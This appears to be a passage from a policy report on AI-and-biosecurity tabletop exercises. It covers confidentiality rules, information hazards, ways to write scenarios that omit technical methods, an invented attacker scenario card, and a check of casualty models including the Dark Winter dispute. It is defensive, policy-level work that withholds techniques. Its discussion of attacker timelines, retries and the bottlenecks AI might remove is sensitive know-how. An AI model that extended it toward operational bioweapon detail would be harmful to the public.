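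The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told a US House subcommittee that companies need clear guidance on which security information they may share under antitrust and export-control law (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Export controls matter at an international workshop because US rules can treat giving controlled technical information to a foreign national as an export, even when both people are in the United States.

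US officials also have legal duties under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request a federal agency's records. An official's notes, an emailed list of participants or a draft report sent for comment can all become agency records. The Act has exemptions for classified information, trade secrets, confidential business information and personal privacy, among other things, but a promise to follow the Chatham House Rule does not itself exempt a record. Meserole also asked for clarity on when the public could obtain information that companies had volunteered to agencies. An organiser can reduce the risk of disclosure by keeping the notes and participant list rather than emailing them to officials.

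The Federal Advisory Committee Act applies when an agency sets up or uses a group that includes outsiders to get the group's collective advice. Such a committee must have a charter and a balanced membership, announce its meetings, and generally open its meetings and documents to the public. A workshop that a policy institute organises on its own initiative normally falls outside the Act, even if officials attend. An agency that invited the same experts and asked them for joint recommendations might fall under it. A real version of the Defense Department committee in the violet-teaming pilot would have had to follow the Act.

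Federal agencies have more freedom when they ask outside experts for individual opinions rather than a group recommendation. If an agency's workshop held a formal group vote, readers could see how much support a recommendation had, but the meeting would look more like an advisory committee.

Companies also face a problem when officials attend, because the Chatham House Rule protects speakers only from people outside the meeting. A regulator in the room hears everything and is free to use it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if joining a voluntary discussion can oblige them to report an incident. That is probably true, though companies also have an interest in keeping their reporting duties narrow.

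### What organisers publish

The clearest statement of a confidentiality rule comes from a meeting that only partly fits this report's subject. The Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans biological weapons, has no standing body of scientific advisers, and its member states were considering whether to create one. On 27 and 28 February 2024, the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of about 150 academies of science, engineering and medicine, held a rehearsal of such a body in Trieste, Italy. The organisers invited 38 participants from 32 countries and 20 online observers. Participants acted as the advisory body and considered a real question, how AI might help or harm biosecurity and international cooperation, rather than an invented attack. They heard three briefings, then held discussions as a full group and in two smaller groups.

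The InterAcademy Partnership's *Proof of Concept Meeting on a BWC Scientific Advisory Body* (2024) states that the meeting was by invitation only and under the Chatham House Rule. It names the chair, the four vice-chairs, the two rapporteurs, the science adviser and the three speakers, and summarises what each speaker said. It also includes a group photograph and refers readers to a list of participants in an annex, which goes against Chatham House's advice to keep the list within the meeting. The organisers don't explain why. Everyone may have consented, or the organisers may have meant the Rule to cover only the discussions, since hosts can apply it to part of a meeting. The report does follow the Rule in its account of the discussions, where it attaches no names to participants' remarks.

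| Source | Confidentiality rule stated | Names published | How the views appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterAcademy Partnership, Trieste | Chatham House Rule | Officers and speakers, with a participant list in an annex | Briefings by name, discussion without names |
| Severance and colleagues, Munich | None given with the participant list | Both co-chairs and all 14 participants | "Several", "most" or "one participant" |
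| Batalis and colleagues, violet-teaming pilot | None | No participants | What "groups" found |
| RAND and NTI, Paris | None in the online summary | No participants in the online summary | What "participants" recommended |

When organisers don't state a confidentiality rule, readers can't tell why information is missing. The violet-teaming pilot's organisers may have promised participants anonymity, or they may have thought that listing participants' expertise was enough. If they did promise anonymity, they could have said so without revealing anything about the participants.

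### Does confidentiality make people more candid?

Confidentiality rules are meant to let participants discuss problems they can't raise in public. A health official may know a response plan has never been tested, and a scientist may think a funder's favourite safeguard is useless. Chatham House recommends its Rule for meetings where loyalty to an employer, a government or a political party might hold people back. If journalists could quote an AI company's engineer by name, the company's press office would probably want to approve the remarks first, and the workshop would hear the company's official position. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that information-sharing between organisations quickly loses its value if people fear legal liability, regulatory penalties or a competitive disadvantage.

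This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. None of these organisations compares what people said in a confidential meeting with what similar people said in an open one. Batalis and colleagues attribute their participants' openness about weaknesses to the order of the sessions. Severance and colleagues named everyone who attended and still reported one participant's blunt opinion that tools for screening the output of biological design tools "aren't very good". Publishing a list of names therefore doesn't stop all frank discussion, at least if the remarks stay anonymous. But these were senior people, many of whom speak in public as part of their work, and a junior employee of an AI company might have refused to come.

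Withholding participants' names can hide who was missing from an exercise. NTI published the names for its exercise, so readers can see that no frontier AI developer took part. They couldn't have known this if the report had only described the participants as leaders in AI, biotechnology and public health.

Anonymous attendance also makes it hard to know whether two reports are independent. Gerald Epstein, a senior scientist at RAND, took part in NTI's Munich exercise in February 2025. RAND and NTI held their Paris workshop the same month, and because its online summary gives no names, readers can't tell how many people attended both. If the two groups overlapped heavily, agreement between them would be much weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups.

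Readers also can't check how the organisers turned a discussion into a summary. According to RAND, participants in Paris agreed that better communication between AI and biosecurity specialists was essential to early warning and response. Everyone may have thought so, or a few people may have made the point without anyone objecting. In the NTI report, "most" participants wanted to reject controls on the data used to train biological AI models or to explore them only in very limited contexts. In a group of 14, that could mean anywhere from eight to 13 people.

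Organisers can report disagreement without naming anyone. One participant in the NTI exercise argued that governments usually have the expertise to make biological weapons and so need AI less, and Severance and colleagues present this as a single person's view. They also report that no participant wanted to "wait and see", which is more precise than claiming broad agreement. The Trieste report lists two seemingly conflicting claims: that AI could narrow the gap between richer and poorer countries, and that it could widen it. The organisers explain that the hopeful claim came from a discussion that left out the cost of adopting and maintaining the systems.

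### Partial remedies

The easiest improvement is for workshop reports to state which confidentiality rule applied, which parts of the meeting it covered, who took the notes and who checked them. This takes a short paragraph and doesn't identify anyone.

Organisers can also let participants review the draft. In Trieste, participants discussed a draft report, suggested changes and accepted a preliminary version as an accurate record before the meeting closed, and the organisers promised to circulate the edited version. People remember a discussion best on the day it happens, and anyone whose objection is missing can ask the organisers to add it. The method probably worked well there partly because the report made no recommendations, so participants only had to agree on what people had said. If they had been approving recommendations, they might have negotiated the wording until nobody objected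 to it. Review also can't reassure a reader who suspects that the whole group shared the same assumptions.

Vote counts would be more precise than "most" and "several". When NTI's participants made their recommendations on each safeguard, the organisers could have held a secret ballot and printed the totals. Severance and colleagues write that punitive measures divided participants sharply. A count would show whether the group split evenly or a few people argued loudly.

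Vote counts can reveal how individuals voted too. If a report names all 14 participants and gives a unanimous result, everyone's vote is public. If the organisers also break the votes down by profession and both DNA suppliers voted the same way, those two votes are public even when the overall result is split. Before the ballot, the organisers could decide to merge any category of fewer than, say, five people with another, and to report a unanimous vote only with the participants' consent. Questionnaires before and after the meeting could provide similar figures and show how many people changed their minds.

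The most thorough option is a fuller record with restricted access. The organisers could keep detailed notes that identify speakers by code number, and store the key separately. An independent reviewer who had signed a non-disclosure agreement could compare the notes with the draft report and publish a short statement on whether the report summarised the discussion fairly and included the main objections. Readers would have to trust the reviewer, but they would no longer depend only on the people who designed the exercise and wrote its conclusions.

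Someone could steal such a record, or a court could demand it. If a federal agency held a copy, members of the public could request it under the Freedom of Information Act, so a university or policy institute is usually a better place to keep it. The organisers would also have to decide whether the notes should include any hazardous details that came up, since a code number hides only the speaker's identity.

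## How can a scenario be specific without giving hazardous detail?

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. The Chatham House Rule does little to reduce this risk because it only keeps speakers anonymous. Scenario writers therefore have to decide what to leave out before the workshop, and each omission limits what participants can judge.

### How true information does harm

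*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) describes several ways true information can be dangerous. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a well-prepared person can develop alone, and sometimes just learning that something is possible is enough. An attention hazard arises when someone points out an especially effective way to cause harm, even one that is already public, because this saves an attacker from searching through countless options.

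Workshop organisers can avoid most data hazards by leaving out sensitive biological data. Attention hazards are harder to avoid because organisers hold these workshops to find the most serious weaknesses. Bostrom warns that the better a defensive discussion identifies those weaknesses, the more useful its conclusions may be to an adversary. For example, a ranked list of the worst gaps in a country's defences could help an attacker even if it contained no biological data.

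*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two historical examples in which the harmful information was that someone else took biological weapons seriously. When Western powers publicly renounced the weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan concluded that those powers thought the weapons were useful, and went on to develop and use its own. Decades later, American worries about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme.

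*Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) argues that hazardous information can be unsafe to repeat even when it is already in print. The article discusses a published experiment on horsepox, a relative of smallpox. Specialists already knew that the result was possible, but the news coverage explained its implications to everyone else. Esvelt, a biologist, thinks each citation of a public hazard makes dangerous details slightly easier to find, so he left the references out of one paragraph of his own article. By the same reasoning, an after-action report that quotes hazardous details from an earlier report, even to criticise them, draws attention to them again.

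### Harmless facts in combination

Lewis and colleagues compare biological information to pieces of a puzzle, which can enable harm together even if none would alone. Similarly, a burglar gains more from knowing that a family is away, that their alarm is broken and where they keep the spare key than from any one of these facts. A piece of biological information is less hazardous when many of the others are still unknown. The most hazardous piece is the one that is hardest to find, and it may be tacit knowledge.

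Remarks that are harmless separately can be hazardous together, particularly in workshops, because organisers deliberately invite people with different expertise. A virologist, a DNA supplier and an AI developer might each make a remark that is routine in their own field, and the notetaker might then put all three on the same page. A reviewer who checks each remark separately would find nothing wrong, so someone has to read the notes as a whole. They also have to compare the notes with earlier reports, since a second exercise may add details that the first left out.

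The danger also depends on who is likely to use the information. Lewis and colleagues argue that when the likely attackers are few and highly skilled, sharing an easily discovered fact does little harm, because they probably know it already. When there may be many unskilled attackers, the same fact could help some of them overcome an obstacle that they couldn't have overcome alone. Information can also become more hazardous as techniques get cheaper. AI systems that find and explain scattered research could also increase the hazard, so detail that seemed acceptable in 2018 may be too much now.

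A list of forbidden topics will miss some hazardous details. Lewis and colleagues write that American policy on hazardous research applied to specified kinds of experiment on specified organisms, but that other work could easily produce dangerous information too.

Secrecy can also do harm. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently couldn't neutralise. With the journal's agreement, they withheld its genetic sequence. This kept the sequence from potential attackers, but also from most of the scientists who might have developed a treatment. When other laboratories eventually obtained samples, their tests contradicted the original findings, including the claim about antitoxins. Mistakes in a workshop's conclusions are also harder to find when few people can see the evidence.

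### Compressing time

A workshop lasts hours or days, while a biological threat could develop over years, so most scenarios skip the time between moves. In the NTI exercise, Severance and colleagues set the three moves on 15 July 2026, 12 August 2026 and 14 August 2027. By the last date, governments are distributing a vaccine and an international commission is investigating the outbreak. The participants act as members of that commission and recommend ways to prevent another attack.

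This let one group consider both the emergency and the longer-term reforms. But the skipped year contains much of what makes a real pandemic difficult, such as vaccines that fail in trials, hospital staff who leave, and governments that reverse their decisions. Skipping it also means the organisers decide how things turn out. If a participant recommends closing schools and the organisers have already written the next move, the new case numbers don't show whether the closure would have worked.

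If the main question is how to prevent an attack, at least one move should take place while the attackers are still preparing. The NTI story begins with an outbreak, and investigators work out afterwards how the attackers prepared it. Participants suggested watching scientific supply chains, digital communications and financial transactions for signs of malicious activity. These suggestions are sensible, but their value depends on how long the attackers spent preparing and how many outsiders they dealt with, and the published moves don't include that timeline.

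Organisers can start a move with a few sentences about some of what happened in the months the exercise skipped. They could say that two vaccines failed, the third arrived four months late, and one province refused to distribute it. Participants would then have to deal with the setback without having played through the events that led to it.

### Compressing the technical chain

Scenario writers also summarize the attacker's work. They state that a step succeeded, what resources it required and how long it took, but leave out the method. For example, they might write that eight people with a rented laboratory finished a stage of their project after seven months. Participants can then discuss who might have noticed the group, but they don't learn what it did in the laboratory.

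In the NTI exercise, investigators find that an extremist group used AI design tools to engineer the virus. The group is well funded, includes trained microbiologists and virologists, and has posed as a biotechnology startup to obtain supplies. This is enough detail to discuss how suppliers check their customers, but the moves leave out how long the engineering took and how many attempts failed, which makes it hard to judge how likely a supplier would have been to catch the group.

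The most important things this kind of compression removes are failures and retries. Participants in the NTI exercise recalled Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons, and al-Qaeda's similar programme. They said these and other groups had failed mainly because they lacked scientific expertise or the authorities stopped them first. A scenario in which every step has already succeeded removes both obstacles.

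As an invented example, suppose an attack requires five steps, each with an independent 50% chance of working on the first try. The chance that all five work the first time is 0.5^5, or about 3%. If an AI system raises the chance for one step to 90%, the total rises to about 6%. The AI has nearly doubled the group's chances, but the group will still probably fail. If a scenario begins with a finished weapon, all five steps have already succeeded, with or without AI, so participants can't see how much the AI helped or how likely the group was to fail.

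A determined group would try again. With a 50% chance each time, a step takes two attempts on average. If each attempt lasts two months, the five steps take 20 months on average, and the improvement to one step saves slightly less than two months. Each retry also costs money, uses up supplies, and gives a supplier or a neighbour another chance to notice something. Real steps aren't independent, and a group that doesn't understand why it failed may never succeed.

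Organisers can include failure without explaining any technique. They can say how many attempts failed, how many months the attackers lost, and what outsiders could have seen. They could also let the facilitator decide at random whether the next attempt works. The odds would be made up, but some participants would investigate an attack that never happens and have to decide how long to continue.

### Choosing what to put in

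The simplest precaution is to use fictional countries and groups. The NTI exercise takes place in an invented country, Ankovia, and its attackers belong to an invented group called KILL-9. This lets organisers avoid accusing a real government or pointing out a weakness in a real laboratory. It also discourages participants from spending the session debating whether a particular organisation would do such a thing. But participants know nothing about Ankovia's police, laws or hospitals, so if an answer depends on any of these, the organisers have to describe them or tell participants to assume their own country's arrangements.

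The scenario should then state what the AI can do. Batalis and colleagues found that detailed assumptions and constraints reduced unproductive "what if" debates, although the looser parts of their scenario produced the most original ideas. It is best to describe the AI's help by its effect on the attackers, such as the time it saves them or the specialist they no longer need to recruit. An organiser can easily adapt such an assumption for another group, and it won't date as quickly as a description of a particular product.

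Organisers can also describe the disease by its effects. Health officials need to know that a laboratory takes nine days to confirm a case and that no vaccine will be ready for six months, but not which biological property causes either delay. A specialist may still be able to guess the mechanism from an unusual combination of effects, so organisers should include only effects that change a decision.

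If some groups need more detail than others, organisers could put it in a need-to-know annex, shared only with the few people whose task depends on it. For example, a specialist checking the timetable might need to know what kind of laboratory work the writers had in mind, while the people playing health ministers wouldn't. An annex that explained the whole attack would itself be hazardous, so it is better to record the specialists' conclusions than their technical reasoning.

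Organisers also need a rule for stopping a discussion that becomes too technical. For example, the facilitator could interrupt whenever someone starts to name materials, quantities, tools or the order of steps, then say whether the step succeeds in the scenario and ask what happens next. The notetaker would leave the remark out, and the speaker could discuss it privately with a specialist reviewer if it seemed important.

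The facilitator should explain this rule at the beginning and apply it to all technical discussion, whether or not it seems dangerous. If the facilitator interrupted only dangerous remarks, everyone would know which ones to remember. Bostrom similarly argues that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can suggest to an adversary that it is valuable. A facilitator without a scientific background may not recognise the problem in time, so a biologist should sit nearby and also have the authority to stop the discussion.

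### Specialist review and two versions of the report

Specialists should review the scenario before the event, because participants can't be made to forget what they have read. Controversial bird flu experiments by two research teams in 2011 show the risk of reviewing too late. According to Lewis and colleagues, an American advisory board considered the hazards only after the teams had submitted their papers for publication, and by then one of the scientists had already presented the work at a conference.

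Esvelt proposes that experts from different fields, with no conflict of interest, confidentially review some hazardous research before the experiments begin. Workshop organisers could have their scenarios reviewed in the same way. The reviewers would ask whether a scenario gives an attacker anything significant beyond what is already widely available, and whether participants could answer the organisers' question with less detail. Lewis and colleagues recommend caution when it is unclear how hazardous something is, because underestimating a hazard usually has worse consequences than overestimating it.

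In a separate proposal for screening DNA orders, Esvelt suggests that experts add dangerous sequences to a private database without seeing one another's additions. Scenario writers could divide a sensitive review in a similar way, so that few people see all the sensitive details. But reviewers who see only part of a scenario are less likely to notice when harmless facts become hazardous in combination, so at least one trusted reviewer still has to see everything.

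A second review should follow the workshop, because the discussion may have produced hazardous detail that wasn't in the scenario. Reviewers may find a conclusion useful to defenders but too dangerous to publish in full. Lewis and colleagues recommend disclosing such information in the way that gives defenders the greatest advantage over attackers. They suggest, for example, verifying who is asking for it.

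Workshop organisers could write two versions of the report. The public version would describe the actors, assumptions, decisions, outcomes and main disagreements. A restricted version would go to people who could fix a particular weakness, such as an AI company's safety team or a DNA supplier. The organisers should state in the public version that a restricted one exists and who reviewed it, without drawing attention to what they found too dangerous to print.

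Even with two versions of the report, the restricted one could leak, and a small supplier overlooked when it was distributed might never learn of its own weakness. Lewis and colleagues describe a similar dilemma with the bird flu experiments, in which publishing more detail could help someone misuse the results but withholding it could make the virus harder to monitor in nature.

### A study that withheld its scenario results

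Sabra, Frieß and colleagues (2026), at Hamburg University and BOKU University in Vienna, withheld more. For *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, they used the Delphi method, in which researchers question the same experts several times and show them the group's earlier answers. They contacted 25 specialists in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Thirteen gave interviews, 12 of them completed the online surveys, and 10 took part in the workshops. They came from public health institutes, military laboratories, universities, industry and non-profit organisations.

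Sabra and colleagues wrote three scenarios about biological weapons, based on earlier red-team exercises. The scenarios varied in how hard it would be to acquire, develop and use the weapon. The experts had two weeks to assess each one on seven criteria:

- development of the agent
- release
- effects on human health
- effects on society
- effects on the economy
- effects on the environment
- mitigation, meaning how far a response could limit the harm.

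In April 2024 the panel discussed the scenarios at a virtual workshop, then developed a fourth with the researchers. Sabra and colleagues withheld the results as potential information hazards, and their article gives no ratings for any of the four scenarios.

In the published survey results, the experts were most concerned about naturally occurring pathogens, which scored 54 points in a ranking, and least concerned about the deliberate release of genetically modified ones, which scored 31. But eight of the 12 experts thought that synthetic biological weapons could become more relevant than conventional ones within ten years. These answers concern broad categories and don't show how the panel rated any particular scenario.

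Withholding the fourth scenario seems reasonable, since a panel of specialists had pooled their knowledge to design a threat. Even the scores could be hazardous, because they would show which of the four threats the panel considered most serious. Sabra and colleagues might still have been able to publish the experts' average disagreement on each criterion across all the scenarios. Readers would then have learned whether specialists with two weeks to prepare could agree about feasibility, but not which threat worried them most.

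The scenario results are secret, so another team could repeat the surveys with different people but not the scenario assessment. This makes the panel's weaknesses matter more. Sabra and colleagues invited no AI specialists and say that, in hindsight, one might have helped. The experts answered the surveys anonymously but could identify one another in the workshops, which may have encouraged them to agree. The researchers had planned to reduce this effect with small mixed groups, but the experts strongly preferred to talk as a full panel.

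### A worked scenario card

The card below illustrates the precautions with an invented threat in an invented country, Maravel. It fits on one page, and a second page could describe Maravel's laws and health service.

| Line on the card | What participants can judge | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Actor: Six extremists want to cause mass illness. Two have laboratory training. | Who might notice such a group, and whether existing checks would stop it | How good the two are at this particular work |
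| Resources: They have a rented laboratory and enough money for 18 months. | What a landlord, bank or supplier might see, and how long the authorities have | The equipment and materials, and whether the group could really get them |
| Assumed AI help: AI systems reduce planning from ten months to six. They do no physical work. | What the group gains from four extra months, and what AI companies could do about it | Which systems the group uses, what it asks them, and whether the saving is realistic |
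| Progress: It is month 12. Two attempts have failed, and each took three months. A third has begun. | How often outsiders have had a chance to notice the group | What the attempts involved, why they failed, and the odds for the third |
| Observable signs: An AI company has closed an account over suspicious biological questions. A DNA supplier has refused an order from a new customer. | Whether each company would report this, and to whom | The questions, the order, and the companies' methods of detection |
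| Decision: Both reports reach the health ministry on the same day. Its officials have 30 minutes to choose their next steps. | Legal powers, responsibilities, and the cost of a false alarm | Whether any of these steps would stop the group |
| Unknowns: Nobody in the ministry knows whether the reports concern the same people, or whether a harmful agent exists. | How much certainty officials want before they act | The answers, which the organisers may reveal in the next move |

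A group assessing safeguards needs all seven lines of the card, but a group playing the health ministry should see only the last three. Otherwise those players would know from the start that the threat was real and wouldn't worry about investigating an innocent customer.

The card also allows a rough comparison with an attack that doesn't use AI. With AI, the group has 12 months left after six months of planning, enough for four attempts. Without AI, it would have eight months left, enough for only two complete attempts. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the group's overall chance would be about 19% with AI and 10% without it. If each attempt had a 50% chance, the figures would be about 94% and 75%.

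So an AI system that gives no help in the laboratory could still matter a great deal, because it leaves more time for failed attempts. How much it matters depends on the odds that each attempt succeeds, which the card doesn't give and most participants couldn't estimate. It would be a mistake to report any of these percentages as the workshop's finding.

Organisers could give another group a second version of the card in which the attackers have no AI help, and therefore no suspended account. In that version, the two failed attempts bring the attackers to month 16, with enough money for two more months. If the officials in both groups chose the same steps, that would suggest the AI part of the story made little difference to the response. Several groups would have to try each version, since two groups may choose different steps simply because they contain different people.

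### Is this too vague for experts?

A virologist might reasonably object that nobody can judge whether the scenario on the card is feasible without knowing the agent, equipment and method. Two trained people might complete one project in a year but never succeed at a different one. Experts have to guess what the writers had in mind. Their guesses may differ, and then the organisers can't learn anything about the threat from their disagreement.

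One answer is to ask about feasibility in broader terms. *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies* describes a framework that the US National Academies developed after the Defense Department and other agencies requested a study in 2016. The framework helps people compare biological capabilities, identify bottlenecks and barriers, and notice when a new technology removes one. Its designers also meant it for experts in neighbouring fields, such as intelligence and public health. A workshop could ask two questions that participants can answer in general terms: which barrier would probably stop the group on the card, and what development would remove it.

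But a broad answer may still be wrong, and some barriers depend on the details that the card omits. It would be better to have a small technical panel assess feasibility before the workshop. The panel would see more detail under stricter rules and tell the organisers whether the assumed resources and delays were believable. The public report could then state how many specialists reviewed the scenario, their kinds of expertise and whether any objected.

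Participants would treat the panel's judgement as an assumption and concentrate on what the card does describe. They can say whether a DNA supplier would report a refused order, or which official has the power to search a laboratory, without knowing what was in the order, and technical detail would mostly distract them from such questions.

The objection is much stronger when organisers use a compressed scenario as evidence that an attack is feasible. Participants in the NTI exercise agreed that its scenario was a realistic threat, given current and expected AI capabilities. But the attackers in the scenario already had the materials and practical skill that several participants considered obstacles, so this judgement is little evidence of how often a real group would get that far.

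## Where do a scenario's casualty figures come from?

Organisers calculate a scenario's death toll from assumptions before the workshop. In the last move of the NTI exercise, participants learned that the fictional virus had infected more than 850 million people and killed 60 million. Two modellers at the consulting firm Deloitte had produced these figures from a short list of assumptions, which Severance and colleagues print in an appendix so that anyone can check what the toll depends on.

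### How the model works

Deloitte's modellers used a compartmental model, a standard tool in epidemiology. It divides a population into groups by state of health and calculates how many people move between the groups over time. Nearly everyone starts as susceptible. People who catch the virus go through an incubation period and then become infectious. Most recover, but some become severely ill, need a ventilator, and then either recover or die. Vaccinated people form another group. The modellers ran the calculation separately for each of the World Health Organization's six regions, starting after air travellers had spread the virus around the world.

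How fast the outbreak grows depends largely on the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

| Assumption | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| R at the start | 2.4 | Outbreaks of a related natural virus in Canada and the United States in 2022 |
| Distancing, masks and similar measures | 40% less spread from day 30 | Data from the COVID-19 pandemic |
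| Incubation period | 4 days | Outbreak data and clinical guidelines |
| Infectious period | 10 days | Outbreak data and clinical guidelines |
| Severe disease | 10% of infections | The scenario's writers |
| Severely ill people who seek care | 90% | The scenario's writers |
| Survival of the severely ill | 95% with a ventilator, none without | Studies of ventilated patients; the scenario's writers |
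| Vaccine | From day 400, at 4 million doses a day | The scenario's writers, with COVID-19 as a guide to the pace |

One of the appendix's tables has several definitions in the wrong rows, so the appendix's text is the better source for checking these values.

The modellers took the speed of the outbreak mostly from real diseases, while the scenario's writers chose how often the disease is severe. None of the assumptions represents AI, so the model would give the same toll for an identical virus made without AI. The 60 million deaths are therefore not evidence of how much AI adds to the danger.

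### Checking the toll

The exact figures are 60.2 million deaths among 856.8 million cases, or 7.0%. The assumptions allow a death rate anywhere from 1.45% to 10%, depending on how many patients get ventilators. Of every 1,000 people infected, 100 become severely ill, and 90 of those seek care. If all 90 get a ventilator, four or five of them die, along with the ten who stayed at home, which gives the lower rate. If there are no ventilators, all 100 die, which gives the higher one.

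The model has 658,226 ventilators worldwide, and each patient needs one for 28 days, so about 23,500 new patients can get one each day. Even if every ventilator had been in use for all 400 days, only about 9.4 million people would have had one, out of nearly 86 million who were or would become severely ill. At least 75 million of the people infected by then, or close to 9% rather than 7%, would eventually die.

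The published rate is lower because the model counts a case on the day of infection but a death only when it happens. When the scenario ends, many infected people are still incubating the virus or sick. Deaths were an even smaller share of cases in the earlier moves, at 1.5% in the first and 2.7% in the second, partly for the same reason.

The scenario also ends on the day vaccination begins, so the published toll doesn't include any lives saved by the vaccine, which the writers assumed to be perfectly effective. By then, about 11% of the world's population has been infected. At 4 million doses a day, vaccinating everyone else would take nearly five years. The figure of 60 million deaths is the count on the day the scenario stops, although Severance and colleagues describe it as the number the pandemic eventually causes.

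### How much one assumption matters

Early in an epidemic, when almost everyone is still susceptible, a simplified version of the model gives the speed of growth in one equation:

(r + 1/4)(r + 1/10) = R/40

Here r is the daily growth rate. The fractions come from the four-day incubation period and the ten-day infectious period, and 40 is four times ten. The equation leaves out the limited spread from severely ill patients. If R is 1, r is zero and the outbreak stays the same size. When r is positive, cases double every 0.693/r days.

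With R at its starting value of 2.4, cases double in about eight and a half days. In the published scenario they doubled about every ten days between the first two moves, so the simplified version is reasonably close. From day 30, the assumed 40% reduction lowers R to 1.44. The table shows what happens if the measures work slightly better or worse.

| Reduction in spread | R | Days for cases to double | Growth over 180 days |
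|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.20 | 50 | 12-fold |
| 40% | 1.44 | 24 | 190-fold |
| 30% | 1.68 | 16 | 2,400-fold |

If the measures cut spread by 30% instead of 40%, there are about 13 times as many cases after six months. By comparison, having no ventilators instead of one for everyone who seeks care raises the number of deaths about sevenfold. Over a year, the difference in cases would grow to nearly 180-fold if the supply of susceptible people were unlimited, but growth slows as infected people increasingly meet others who have already had the disease.

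The published totals grow more slowly than the equation predicts, doubling every 33 days on average between the second and third moves. This may be because the worst-hit region was running short of susceptible people while the virus was still rare elsewhere. The appendix gives no regional totals, so it is hard to tell whether this explains the whole difference.

The modellers chose a 40% reduction because they expected the measures to work about as well as they had against COVID-19, which also spreads mainly through respiratory droplets. But the model keeps that figure constant in every region for more than a year, whereas real governments tighten and relax their rules, and people get tired of following them. If the reduction were 50%, with the same attackers, virus and AI tools, the simplified equation would give tens of millions of cases by the third move instead of hundreds of millions.

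### The dispute over Dark Winter

An assumption about transmission also caused a long argument over Dark Winter, the smallpox exercise of June 2001. Its script, *Dark Winter* (Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, 2001), contains the briefings that the organisers gave to the current and former officials playing the National Security Council. At their third meeting, the players saw a projection in which cases rose tenfold with each generation of spread, meaning each round of people infected by the previous one. In the projection, cases went from 3,000 in mid-December to 3 million by 6 February, with a million deaths. *Dark Winter* describes these numbers as "highly speculative".

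The projection followed from the assumptions that attacks in three cities had infected 3,000 people and that each case would infect ten more. The organisers based the rate of ten on European outbreaks between 1958 and 1973, according to *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002), a CIDRAP News summary of their own account. But those outbreaks varied widely. In *Unprepared*, a book about global health emergencies, Lakoff writes that the designers examined 34 of them and took a 1972 outbreak in Yugoslavia as their model. They chose it because its rate would produce a cascading crisis, not because it was the most likely.

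Within six months, other researchers had published lower estimates. Raymond Gani and Steve Leach, at a British research centre, calculated that each case in a modern industrialised country would probably infect four to six people. They thought the number might briefly reach 10 to 12 before doctors recognised the disease, but said estimates of 10 to 20 came from unusual outbreaks (reported in CIDRAP News, *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient could infect 10 to 12*, 2001). Meltzer, Damon and colleagues assumed that each case would infect three people in *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon* (2001). In their model, quarantine alone could stop the disease if health workers isolated at least half of the people with obvious symptoms each day.

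Small differences in the rate have large effects after several generations. Starting from the same 3,000 people, a rate of five gives 375,000 new cases in the fourth generation, and a rate of three gives 81,000.

J. Michael Lane, a former director of the smallpox eradication programme at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, thought even five infections per patient was too high. He said in Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat* that patients rarely infected more than two or three people, partly because contagious patients usually felt too ill to leave their beds. He also called it "totally unrealistic" to assume that the authorities would fail to isolate the sick.

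Later work on the European outbreaks supports Lane's second objection. *Detecting Differential Transmissibilities That Affect the Size of Self-Limited Outbreaks* compares the people who brought smallpox into Europe between 1958 and 1973 with those who caught it there, and estimates that control measures reduced transmission by about 75%. If the same reduction had applied in Dark Winter after the first round of spread, each case would have infected 2.5 people instead of ten, and the fourth generation would have had about 190,000 cases instead of 3 million.

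Some evidence supported the organisers. In 1970, a man with smallpox in a hospital in Meschede, Germany, infected 19 people, including a visitor who had only briefly entered the lobby. Estimates of the transmission rate also still differed widely after the dispute. *Logistics of community smallpox control through contact tracing and ring vaccination* treats two to five as plausible for historical smallpox, while *Modeling for a Smallpox-vaccination Policy against Possible Bioterrorism in Japan* uses 6.87, taken from estimates that ran as high as 10.1. Weiss, Weiss and colleagues argued in *Rethinking Smallpox* (2004) that policymakers had still not adequately considered what a competent attack could do.

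Dark Winter's advisers also told the players that they expected to contain the epidemic. They presented the 3 million cases as the worst outcome, possible only if no more vaccine arrived and broad containment measures proved impossible. A transmission rate of ten is therefore defensible for the weeks before anyone recognises the disease, but much harder to defend over many generations of spread once a country has closed its schools and is looking for every patient.

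A deeper problem with borrowing a transmission rate from a past outbreak is that the rate depends on local circumstances, such as how many people have been vaccinated, according to *Transmission patterns of smallpox*, a review of outbreaks since the Second World War. *Dark Winter and the spring of 1972* (2006) makes a similar criticism of the exercise, whose designers based their epidemiological assumptions on the Yugoslav outbreak but ignored the social conditions in which it had spread.

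### When a severe scenario is justified

In *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"*, O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby (2002) replied that they had built the exercise to examine the problems senior policymakers would face after an attack, not to forecast an epidemic. They said their assumptions about smallpox "were not intended to be definitive mathematical predictors". The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's web page on the exercise, *Dark Winter*, likewise describes the modelling inputs as fictional. On this view, organisers choose a severe case because it forces participants to make decisions that a mild, quickly contained outbreak would let them avoid.

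This is a good reply when the conclusion would hold even with a much smaller toll. During the exercise, the players disagreed about whether the president should take control of the National Guard from the states. A governor objected, and nobody was sure who had the authority. That uncertainty, like the officials' unfamiliarity with quarantine, would matter in an outbreak of 300 cases as well as in one of 300,000.

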